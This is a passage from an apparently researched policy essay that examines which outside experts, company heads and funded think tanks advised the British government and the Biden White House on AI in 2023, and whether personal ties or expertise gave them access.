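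The OECD's *Barriers and challenges for transnational co-operation around scientific advice* argues that people come to trust each other by working together repeatedly, and that they can't be ordered to do so. For example, countries around the Baltic Sea hold an annual exercise called Balex Delta, which participating organisations say is vital for testing whether each country is ready.

The evidence for these recommendations comes from a survey, case studies and workshop discussions, which are good at revealing practical difficulties. Respondents confirmed, for instance, that it is hard to find out who coordinates scientific advice in another country. They also said that governments often have no formal way to check the quality of advice in a crisis, and rely instead on trusted sources, peer review and consensus. This supports the idea that officials use trust in place of checking. But the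 OECD didn't compare countries with strong networks to similar countries without them to see which handled the same kind of crisis better, so it can't say how much difference the networks make.

Some of the OECD's examples also suggest that a lack of trust isn't always the problem. During the Zika epidemic, Brazilian law limited the sharing of clinical data and samples with other countries, and closer ties between scientists couldn't have solved that. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, an American agency relied on a two-day meeting of a scientific panel to assess the advice it received. The OECD doesn't say whether the panel's members already knew the agency, but the case shows that officials can sometimes have advice checked in a few days instead of taking an adviser's word for it.

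Other emergencies would leave no time for this. A large eruption of charged material from the sun can reach the Earth within 17 to 24 hours of being detected, and can damage satellites and electricity grids. An expert who first met the relevant officials after the detection would have little chance to win their trust. But the OECD expects warnings to come from specialised agencies, such as the UK Met Office's space weather centre, so the agency's reputation and a procedure for passing on warnings may be what must exist beforehand.

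### From lobbyists to advisers in a crisis

Lobbying revenue measures the access that lobbyists sell, or what clients hope that access will achieve, and not whether politicians follow lobbyists' advice. A client who pays a lobbyist $50,000 for access to a senator may get a meeting without changing the senator's vote. In *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi list lobbying's effect on government policy as one of the main unresolved problems in the field. An expert who wants to change a decision therefore can't assume that the 24% loss of revenue corresponds to a similar loss of influence.

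Lobbyists also work for clients, and politicians know it. Officials may need a long relationship before they trust someone whose client stands to gain from the advice, but may more quickly believe a scientist with no obvious interest in the outcome. If so, the lobbying studies would overstate how much prior ties matter for independent experts. But lobbyists can also offer donations and campaign help, while most scientists have only their advice to offer and so may depend more on being trusted.

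Most of this research concerns ordinary politics, where officials have time to meet people and can put off a decision. During COVID-19, governments badly needed epidemiologists. Ministers in a crisis like that may care less about whether they have met an expert before, but they also have less time to find and check a stranger. Prior ties could therefore matter more or less in a crisis than they do in the lobbying data.

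The closest these data come to a crisis is a surge of lobbying on one subject, perhaps because Congress is considering a major bill. Bertrand and colleagues found that when spending on a subject grew by 10%, the number of lobbyists working on it grew by about 5%. Most of the newcomers were not specialists, and the specialists already working on the subject didn't earn more. Lobbyists with a background in party politics were less likely to specialise. An expert who waits for her subject to become important may therefore find that it has also attracted many less knowledgeable people who understand Congress better than she does.

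## Whom did the British government consult on AI in 2023, and how did it know them?

In March 2023 the British government thought it too early to regulate foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. By November it had a team testing these models for dangers, promises from the leading companies of early access, and an international declaration on the risks. Official documents, evidence to Parliament and journalists' interviews show fairly well which outsiders advised it in those months, but less about who first suggested them.

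### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 his government published a white paper on AI that put growth ahead of emerging risks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a GovAI history (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The white paper left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection.

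The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Ian Hogarth, a British tech investor, signed it. In April the government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, initially meant to build Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage businesses to adopt the technology.

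On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by all three, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June Sunak told a London tech conference that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). He also announced a global summit on AI safety. On 18 June the government made Hogarth chair of the Taskforce, which now focused on safety.

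In July the government closed the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised it since 2019. In September the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its first progress report (2023) announced an advisory board. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. All 28 countries there, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, as Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, told MPs the following week at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. On the second day of the summit the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth and the advisory board, according to its press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

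### Two introductions to Sam Altman

The best-documented personal route into this process was through Henry de Zoete, a political adviser turned tech entrepreneur. He was a special adviser, which is a minister's political appointee, at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. Dunn (2026) writes in *The silent coup*, an investigation for the New Statesman, that he worked with Dominic Cummings at the department and again on the Vote Leave campaign for Brexit. Cummings later became Boris Johnson's chief adviser, and on his first day in Downing Street, in July 2019, he wore an OpenAI T-shirt, when few people had heard of the company.

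Dunn reports that de Zoete had also worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The most likely connection is Y Combinator, a Californian firm that funds and coaches start-ups. It backed a company that de Zoete founded in 2014, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, and Altman became Y Combinator's president that year. If that is the connection, "worked with" could mean anything from a close relationship to a few sessions of advice.

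In Dunn's account, de Zoete arrived in Downing Street in 2022 and went to see Simon Case, the head of the civil service. He told Case that senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic had just warned the White House that they couldn't fully explain how their models behaved or say how dangerous they might be. De Zoete arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a deepfake, an AI imitation of a real person's voice.

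De Zoete's jobs are on public record, but the account of the briefing comes from Dunn's interviews, mostly with people who asked not to be named. The dates are also a little uncertain. According to his official biography, de Zoete began advising the prime minister on AI only in 2023. However, he had sat on the Cabinet Office board since 2020, so he could have gone to see Case in 2022 without any new job. That would make his tie to the government partly formal.

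The companies would probably have reached ministers without de Zoete, since they had already gone to Washington on their own initiative and evidently wanted governments to listen. As a broker who knew both sides, he may have saved them some weeks or months.

A second broker, Matt Clifford, had introduced Altman to Sunak even earlier. In the summer of 2022, Reid Hoffman, an American investor on OpenAI's board, showed Clifford a version of ChatGPT after a board meeting of Entrepreneur First, an investment company Clifford had co-founded. Clifford asked whether Hoffman had shown it to any governments, and he hadn't. Clifford had just begun to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a new public funder of ambitious research. According to Clarke's (2025) Observer profile, *Matt Clifford*, Clifford then used his contacts at ARIA to set up a meeting between Altman and Sunak, who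 was about to become prime minister.

The meeting seems to have had little immediate effect. Several people told Clarke that the demonstration impressed Sunak but that he didn't grasp its implications, and that the public reaction to ChatGPT caught him off guard. In its white paper months later, the government still held back from regulating foundation models. The introduction gave Altman early access to Sunak, but policy moved only once millions of people had used ChatGPT. The meeting may have made Sunak quicker to act at that point, but he also had extensive Silicon Valley connections, as Ritchie and colleagues point out.

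### The other advisers

Eight people are prominent in the record of 2023. The Citizens, a British journalistic non-profit that investigated the Taskforce, is the source for some of their earlier links to government. The source for Hogarth's credentials is the government's press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

| Adviser | Earlier tie to the British government | Part in 2023 | Sources |
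|---|---|---|---|
| Henry de Zoete, entrepreneur | Special adviser 2010–13; Cabinet Office board from 2020 | Prime minister's adviser on AI | *Henry De Zoete*; Dunn |
| Matt Clifford, investor | Chair of ARIA from 2022 | Joint organiser of the summit; vice-chair of the advisory board | Clarke; Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Ian Hogarth, investor | None recorded | Chair of the Taskforce | *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* |
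| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Attended a meeting of the government's pandemic science group, at Cummings's invitation | Briefed Sunak on whether AI threatened human survival; agreed to give access to models | The Citizens; Dunn; TIME |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Met Sunak in 2022 through Clifford; had worked with de Zoete | Met Sunak at least twice; agreed to give access to models | Clarke; Dunn; TIME |
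| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | None recorded | Warned a Cabinet Office minister about superintelligence | Dunn |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | None recorded | Advisory board; chair of an international scientific report | Frontier AI Taskforce; Science, Innovation and Technology Committee |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | None recorded | Advisory board | Frontier AI Taskforce |

These sources record no earlier tie for half of them. Some ties may have gone unrecorded, but each of the four also had a reputation that an official could have discovered by reading or asking around.

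Hogarth had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and had founded a start-up, Songkick, and a venture capital fund. The government also cited his connections across the AI industry. He had made his opinions public in the spring, when he signed the pause letter and wrote that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". He told a House of Lords inquiry, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), that his instructions were to report to the prime minister and the technology secretary and to build a research team quickly. The public record does not show who put his name forward.

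Hinton, whose research helped start the current era of AI, met the Cabinet Office minister Alex Burghart soon after ChatGPT came out. Officials had been worrying about chatbots running amok and launching nuclear weapons. Hinton took that seriously too, but according to someone who was there, he was more concerned about persuasion. Donald Trump had sent a crowd to the Capitol just by tweeting, he said, and nobody thought Trump was superintelligent. Dunn reports no decision that came out of the meeting, so his account shows that a famous scientist could get a minister's attention, but not whether he changed the minister's mind.

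Bengio is the clearest case of a new relationship. He works in Montréal and shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and a third researcher. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technologies, told MPs that the advisory board "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio". Hogarth became chair in June, and by early November Bengio had agreed to lead a report on the state of AI science for all 28 countries. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government wanted Bengio partly because he saw the urgency and would commit to finishing by the next summit, which organisers expected in about six months.

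Officials may still have relied on someone who knew Bengio. The Citizens found that David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped plan the Taskforce's research, had studied under Bengio, but there is no evidence that Krueger introduced him to officials.

Christiano had run the team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended. He then co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for dangerous abilities before their release. Very few people had that experience in 2023, and a government looking for it might have found Christiano even without a mutual friend.

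The rest of the seven-member board was much closer to the state. It included the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the national body for the medical royal colleges. With Clifford, who held a public post at ARIA, five of the seven came from inside government or an established institution, and the two AI researchers came from outside.

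### What the advice changed

The three company heads had the most visible access, and the meeting of 24 May is the obvious place to look for their influence. Accounts of it differ. TIME, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks and then invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. Ritchie and colleagues write that the company heads argued that Britain could lead such a summit. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global AI summit in London.

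TIME also reports that Sunak asked the three why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the Center for AI Safety published that statement six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or the witnesses may have merged two conversations.

Sunak gives the three men a good deal of credit. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute's origin to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where he recalls them telling him that AI was accelerating and that its pace surprised even them. But the government had already funded the Taskforce in April. The May meeting might explain the Taskforce's turn towards safety, which became public within a month. By the time of the interview, Sunak was no longer a disinterested witness. In 2025 he had sought official clearance for a paid role as a senior adviser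 to Anthropic, according to *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) from ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' new jobs.

The promise of early access to models is the firmest result of the meeting, though settling what it meant in practice took months. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system and a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request, accepted that they could test the models through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. In a separate compromise, prompted by the worry that the companies might watch the tests, the companies agreed not to keep logs and the government's testers agreed not to enter classified information. TIME reports that officials thought keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them.

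The companies had leverage because they owned models that the government needed and couldn't compel them to hand over. Sunak would have had to bargain with Altman even if nobody in Downing Street had ever met him, so officials' willingness to listen to company heads in 2023 is weak evidence that personal ties matter. An independent scientist who controls no models can't expect the same reception.

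It is even harder to tell how any single briefing affected government policy. Between March and June, ministers also saw ChatGPT's rapid growth, two open letters signed by prominent researchers, and criticism of the white paper in both houses of Parliament. De Zoete's briefing could help explain the change of course that followed, but so could each of these, and no minister in the sources says that any one of them was decisive.

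### The bodies that already had formal ties

Long service to government did not guarantee the AI Council a hearing in 2023. It had advised on national security, defence, data ethics, skills and regulation, and had contributed to the 2021 national AI strategy and the March 2023 white paper. The government closed it on 7 July, thanking its members and explaining in *AI Council* (2023) that their terms, which could last up to three years, were ending. The technology department planned to set up a wider group of expert advisers covering more than AI, and said it would continue to draw on former members.

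Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had served on the Council, appeared beside Hogarth before the Communications and Digital Committee that September. He said that talk of a lack of expertise in government left him "a little annoyed". He had worked with government for seven years, during which he and his colleagues had tried to connect it with publicly funded research, including a £30 million centre on responsible AI. He was baffled by how little attention these investments received once ChatGPT appeared.

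Lawrence still had some access. He told the same hearing that he had chaired a group for the technology department to feed ideas into the Taskforce. The group had no proposal on defence, because ideas were hard to get from that community. Hogarth had made national security his first priority, so Lawrence's group was a poor match for what the Taskforce wanted, however well officials knew him.

The Alan Turing Institute, which a group of universities founded in 2015 with government funding, was in a similar position. It worked closely with the state, and Jean Innes, its new chief executive, told the peers that it was the first public partner of MI5, the domestic security service. Yet it was not on the first list of partners that the Frontier AI Taskforce announced in September. The organisations on that list were mostly American and included ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety, the cybersecurity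 firm Trail of Bits and the Collective Intelligence Project, a small non-profit.

Mian told MPs in November that the Turing Institute was "absolutely" among the academic and civil society bodies that the government had built on. He listed it with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade association techUK, and mentioned events and discussions with them before the summit. But for technical expertise, he said the government had worked with "quite a small set of organisations", some of them small themselves. The new AI Safety Institute planned to work with the Turing Institute, according to the IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*. Still, in 2023 the government seems to have consulted the national institute for AI more as one of many interested parties than as a main source of technical advice.

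The sources suggest that officials had decided they needed a different kind of expert. That, rather than De Zoete and Clifford's ties to Altman, may explain why he reached the prime minister while a council of professors received a letter of thanks. Hogarth argued that private companies had driven the most advanced work over the previous decade, leaving the state without people who could judge it. When he arrived in June, the technology department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Innes agreed that most cutting-edge work was happening in industrial labs. One of Dunn's sources complained that the old advisory system was full of professors and vice-chancellors, with too few people who had worked in tech companies.

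Hogarth's appointment also suggests that private contacts did not decide everything. The government gave the year's most important outside post on AI to someone with no recorded tie to it. He had a public reputation, industry contacts and a view of the risks that matched the direction Sunak was moving in. Some institutional ties also proved very strong. The security agencies got three of the seven seats on the advisory board, and the head of GCHQ already had contact with the prime minister.

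Several personal ties were also hard to separate from institutional ones. Clifford arranged Altman's meeting through a public agency, and de Zoete held a formal seat on the Cabinet Office board. Critics of the Taskforce traced Hassabis's and Clifford's links to government back to Cummings, who had brought Hassabis into pandemic meetings and conceived ARIA. But Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020, well before Clifford became ARIA's chair, and there is no evidence that Cummings recommended anybody in 2023.

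My overall reading has to allow for how few cases there are.

One company head got an early hearing through personal introductions, but for the appointments that followed, having the expertise and outlook Sunak wanted appears to have mattered at least as much as personal connections.

### Conflicts of interest and a narrow circle

The ties that made these advisers useful also drew criticism. Shortly before the summit, The Citizens set out its findings in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, arguing that people with links to the big AI companies, and to a single school of thought, were focusing policy on distant catastrophes rather than on harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and disinformation.

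Much of the case concerned financial ties. Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. Bengio's research institute, Mila, had received $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and the department didn't answer when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in it.

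The other part concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on extreme risks from AI. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to it. Christiano was a technical adviser to one of them, Open Philanthropy, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. At the time, he also worked for OpenAI and shared a home with Open Philanthropy's executive director.

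These specific claims about relationships show a small, closely connected field, but they don't show that anyone gave slanted advice. The Citizens goes further only by asking questions, such as what part Clifford's connections played in his selection, which it doesn't answer. The two parts of the case also fit together poorly, since a researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone is an odd ally for a company that wants to sell it freely, unless, as the critics suspect, the company expects strict rules to keep out its smaller rivals.

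Clifford addressed that suspicion before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to control it to its own benefit. He said that small firms didn't have to hand over their models for testing, and that companies building unusually powerful systems should face unusual scrutiny. This is a fair answer for small firms that build products with other companies' models, but a less complete one for a future rival trying to build a powerful model of its own.

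Members of the House of Lords raised gaps in the board's membership, and Baroness Harding observed that it had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience because he was only 11 weeks into the job, and told the Communications and Digital Committee that more members would follow. He said Stokes-Lampard could speak for patients, and that the emphasis on national security was a question of what to tackle first. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported that, in the week the government announced the board, the Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce to push for workers' rights.

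Officials thought the complaint about a narrow agenda went too far. Mian said civil society groups with varied interests had attended the summit. Clifford described a demonstration there in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. The summit therefore covered present harms, but that doesn't address Harding's point about the board, whose expertise was mostly in AI research or national security.

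The government dealt most openly with Hogarth's conflicts of interest. He took no salary and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. He told the peers that he and the department's most senior civil servant had reviewed every investment he had made, and that selling was "reasonably expensive". The committee's chair thought some conflict was inevitable when a government recruits from industry, and urged the department to publish what it had done. For everyone else, the Frontier AI Taskforce promised only that appointments would follow the department's normal policy. Byline Times asked what this meant in practice and got no reply.

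Clifford's post ended a week after the summit. When an MP asked why he wasn't joining the new institute, he replied that his shareholders were patient, "but not infinitely patient". He later advised the Labour government too, and the criticism continued. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that he had financial interests in almost 500 tech firms. He has since joined Anthropic to run its international affairs. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* attacked the move for further tightening American companies' hold on British politics.

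If an adviser takes a related job years later, officials have a reason to ask the next well-connected investor who offers to help where he or she expects to work afterwards. The later job can't show that the adviser's advice in 2023 was biased.

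## Whom did Washington consult on AI in 2023, and how did it know them?

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal. It told agencies to do dozens of things, including collecting information from companies that train the most powerful models, guarding against discrimination by algorithms and hiring AI specialists. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

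Congress passed no major AI law in 2023, so the executive order is the best place to look for advisers' influence. Several of the most prominent advisers in Washington had worked in the White House, some only a year or two earlier. In Britain, by contrast, the most important outside post on AI went to an investor with no recorded tie to the government.

### From a Georgetown think tank to the White House

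The best-documented chain of relationships starts with Open Philanthropy, a funder that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It gave another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), and CSET had almost no other funding.

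CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held several senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who had run CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. These details come from government documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law and described in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

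Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and think tanks for jobs that need unusual skills. During this temporary posting, called a secondment, the expert keeps their job at the home institution. The institution usually keeps paying their salary and benefits, and the agency may reimburse it. The agency can therefore get a specialist without creating a permanent post and finding someone who will leave a university to fill it.

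Georgetown paid Buchanan and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, so Open Philanthropy's money doesn't seem to have paid for his work in the White House. But Open Philanthropy had earlier funded the think tank where he and Matheny worked together.

According to the Washington Examiner, Buchanan played an important part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the government. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts.

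Open Philanthropy's $97 million did not necessarily buy it a route into the White House, because officials knew Matheny well before CSET existed. He had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. In 2018 Congress appointed him to a national commission on AI and security, according to a profile by ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland. He might well have got a senior White House job in 2021 without the grant.

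As with lobbyists' fees, it is hard to separate the effect of his contacts from that of his abilities. The grant probably made more difference to Buchanan. It let Matheny assemble a team and watch its work for two years, so he already knew Buchanan's work when he needed someone for the White House.

### RAND and the executive order

Matheny became head of the RAND Corporation in July 2022, according to the OECD's *Jason Matheny*, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. RAND is a large non-profit research organisation that has advised the American government for 75 years. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May another $10 million to study biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both. Including its money for CSET, Open Philanthropy had now given $112.5 million to two organisations he had led.

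Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had also worked at IARPA and in the White House, where he and Matheny were colleagues. Politico obtained an email that Alstott sent on 19 April 2023 to several people in the Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up. He attached a plan to require companies to get a government license to work on advanced AI, and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He also said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said the document was not yet final.

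RAND and its critics agree that RAND staff helped the White House with the executive order, but they disagree about how much. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Matheny from its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, which contains most of the public dispute. Cruz cited a second Politico article, from December 2023, which reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. He also wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order.

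A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 RAND told Fox News Digital that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had provided expertise on request.

These accounts could all be true. Alstott's team might have sent several pages of draft text at the White House's request, and officials might have rewritten most of it. Cruz isn't neutral either. In his letter, he mainly accuses the administration of planning to censor speech, and he wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies.

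Alstott's public testimony provides a partial check. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on 19 September, 41 days before Biden signed the order. Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six". The table compares the recommendations with section 4.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters should report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large training runs | Required owners to report clusters and their capacity; told officials to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers training large models |
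| Developers of the most powerful models should protect them from theft | Required developers to report what protections they had |
| Independent assessors should test these models, and the government could hold unsafe ones back | Required developers to report the results of safety tests; gave nobody the power to hold a model back |
| Companies and agencies should have a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing comparable |
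| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, should check their customers | Told officials to write a screening framework that covered customers, and to make federally funded life scientists buy from suppliers that followed it |
| Suppliers should screen synthetic genetic material above a certain length for danger | Covered this in the same framework, but set no length |

The order adopted five of the six in a weaker or narrower form and left out the safe harbour, so Cruz overstated the match. For example, Alstott compared his independent assessments to the reviews aviation regulators carry out before rocket launches, whereas the order required a company to disclose its test results but allowed it to release the model whatever the results were.

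The closest match is the computing threshold. Alstott suggested applying the security rules to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations in total, which he described as several times more than any existing system had needed. The order used the same threshold for its reporting rule until the Commerce Department could set its own.

For computing clusters, however, Alstott suggested a threshold of about 10,000 advanced chips, while the order set it at 10^20 operations per second. A leading chip of 2023 could perform roughly 1 to 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster needed about 50,000 to 100,000 of them to reach the order's threshold.

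An identical threshold of 10^26 is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show who took it from whom. The White House may have taken it from RAND, Alstott may have been publicly recommending something officials had already settled on, or both may have picked it up from other researchers. The match fits RAND's admission that it helped with some provisions.

The White House had several reasons to consult RAND. Matheny had left the White House only 16 months before Biden signed the order, so his former colleagues there presumably remembered him. RAND also has a strong reputation and manages four federally funded research centres, so officials with a question about security might have called it even if they had never met Matheny or Alstott. The two grants of 2023 came too late to create any of these ties, though they may have paid for staff who could answer the White House's questions.

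### Fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in congressional offices. It did this through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and helps place them in government or think tanks. The placements last one or two years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*.

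Politico reports that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By October 2023 it was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. They were well placed to affect legislation. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was working on AI bills mainly with three other senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

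Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licensing AI companies, and Blumenthal had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce Committees.

An Open Philanthropy web page said fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and with educating members of Congress and their colleagues. The offices described a smaller role:

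- Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, but said the senator made his own decisions.
- Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides.
- Young's said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking".
- An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a law about chips and science, and that the committee had since hired the fellow full-time.

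Rounds's office didn't reply. Photographs show that his fellow and Heinrich's attended a closed meeting on AI between senators and company heads that September.

A fellow can earn credibility much faster than an outside adviser, because someone who works down the corridor might answer in a week the eight checkable questions that took the outsider in the earlier example two years. She also doesn't need to know the senator beforehand, because Horizon makes the introduction. The programme weakens the claim that experts can't form useful ties quickly, at least when somebody else arranges the placement and pays the salary. But Horizon had to exist first, and Open Philanthropy had begun planning the fellowship before ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject in Congress.

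Critics asked whether the fellows brought the funder's views into the offices where they worked. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, said the programme didn't pursue particular policies, assign fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. However, Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Even without screening, a programme that specialises in AI and biosecurity probably attracts many applicants who already worry about both.

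Zwetsloot also said that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but he didn't answer when asked how much of its funding still came from there. Tax filings give a partial answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles them, lists an $11.8 million grant in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, about four times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first fellows. A non-profit that relies heavily on one donor can still make its own decisions, but it would have good reason not to annoy that donor.

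Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator that recommends donating to Horizon, counts more than 50 placements in its assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. It reports that every fellow found a placement and that everyone who finished stayed in policy or public service. If that continues, a placement of one or two years could produce contacts that last much longer. But Founders Pledge relied partly on interviews with fellows and admits that it is too early to judge the effect on their careers.

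Other private bodies also paid for government staff. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science run fellowships similar to Horizon's. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, indirectly paid the chief of staff of the White House science office while he worked there.

### Company heads and the Insight Forums

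The heads of AI companies had little trouble getting meetings. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in July leading companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. OpenAI's Sam Altman also urged Congress to license companies developing advanced AI. As in Britain, these companies had leverage because they controlled the models.

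Schumer held a series of closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, where senators could question invited guests. The first, in September 2023, brought together heads of technology companies and AI researchers. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, writes that critics objected to senators seeking advice mostly from executives who hoped to profit from AI. But Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was at least one prominent critic who attended. She has argued that worries about human extinction distract from the harm that AI already does.

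Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first forum, and a former top aide to Schumer had become one of its policy executives. An expert pointed this out to Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), whose *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* studies industry influence. The prior tie may have helped Microsoft. But Microsoft was also one of the world's largest technology companies and had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so Schumer could have wanted two of its people there anyway.

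Ordinary Senate hearings were smaller. The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists only three witnesses at the hearing where Alstott testified. One came from RAND and one from CSET, both of which had received money from Open Philanthropy. The third came from another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Senator Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The witnesses had more than access, since Romney evidently believed them, though he seems to have been frightened already.

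Newcomers also met with lawmakers. Daniel Colson, a 30-year-old entrepreneur who had founded a cryptocurrency company, launched the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in August 2023. By 20 October it had met two dozen lawmakers, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). Colson had once been active in effective altruism, so he had some connection to people already working on AI risk. But meeting that many lawmakers in about two months suggests that they were fairly easy to reach that autumn, at least for a group with opinion polls to show and money from the technology and finance industries.

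### The authors of the Blueprint

Some of the strongest critics of this network also had ties to the White House. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, co-wrote the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in 2022. It covers problems such as discriminatory algorithms, as well as people's need to know when a machine has helped make a decision about them.

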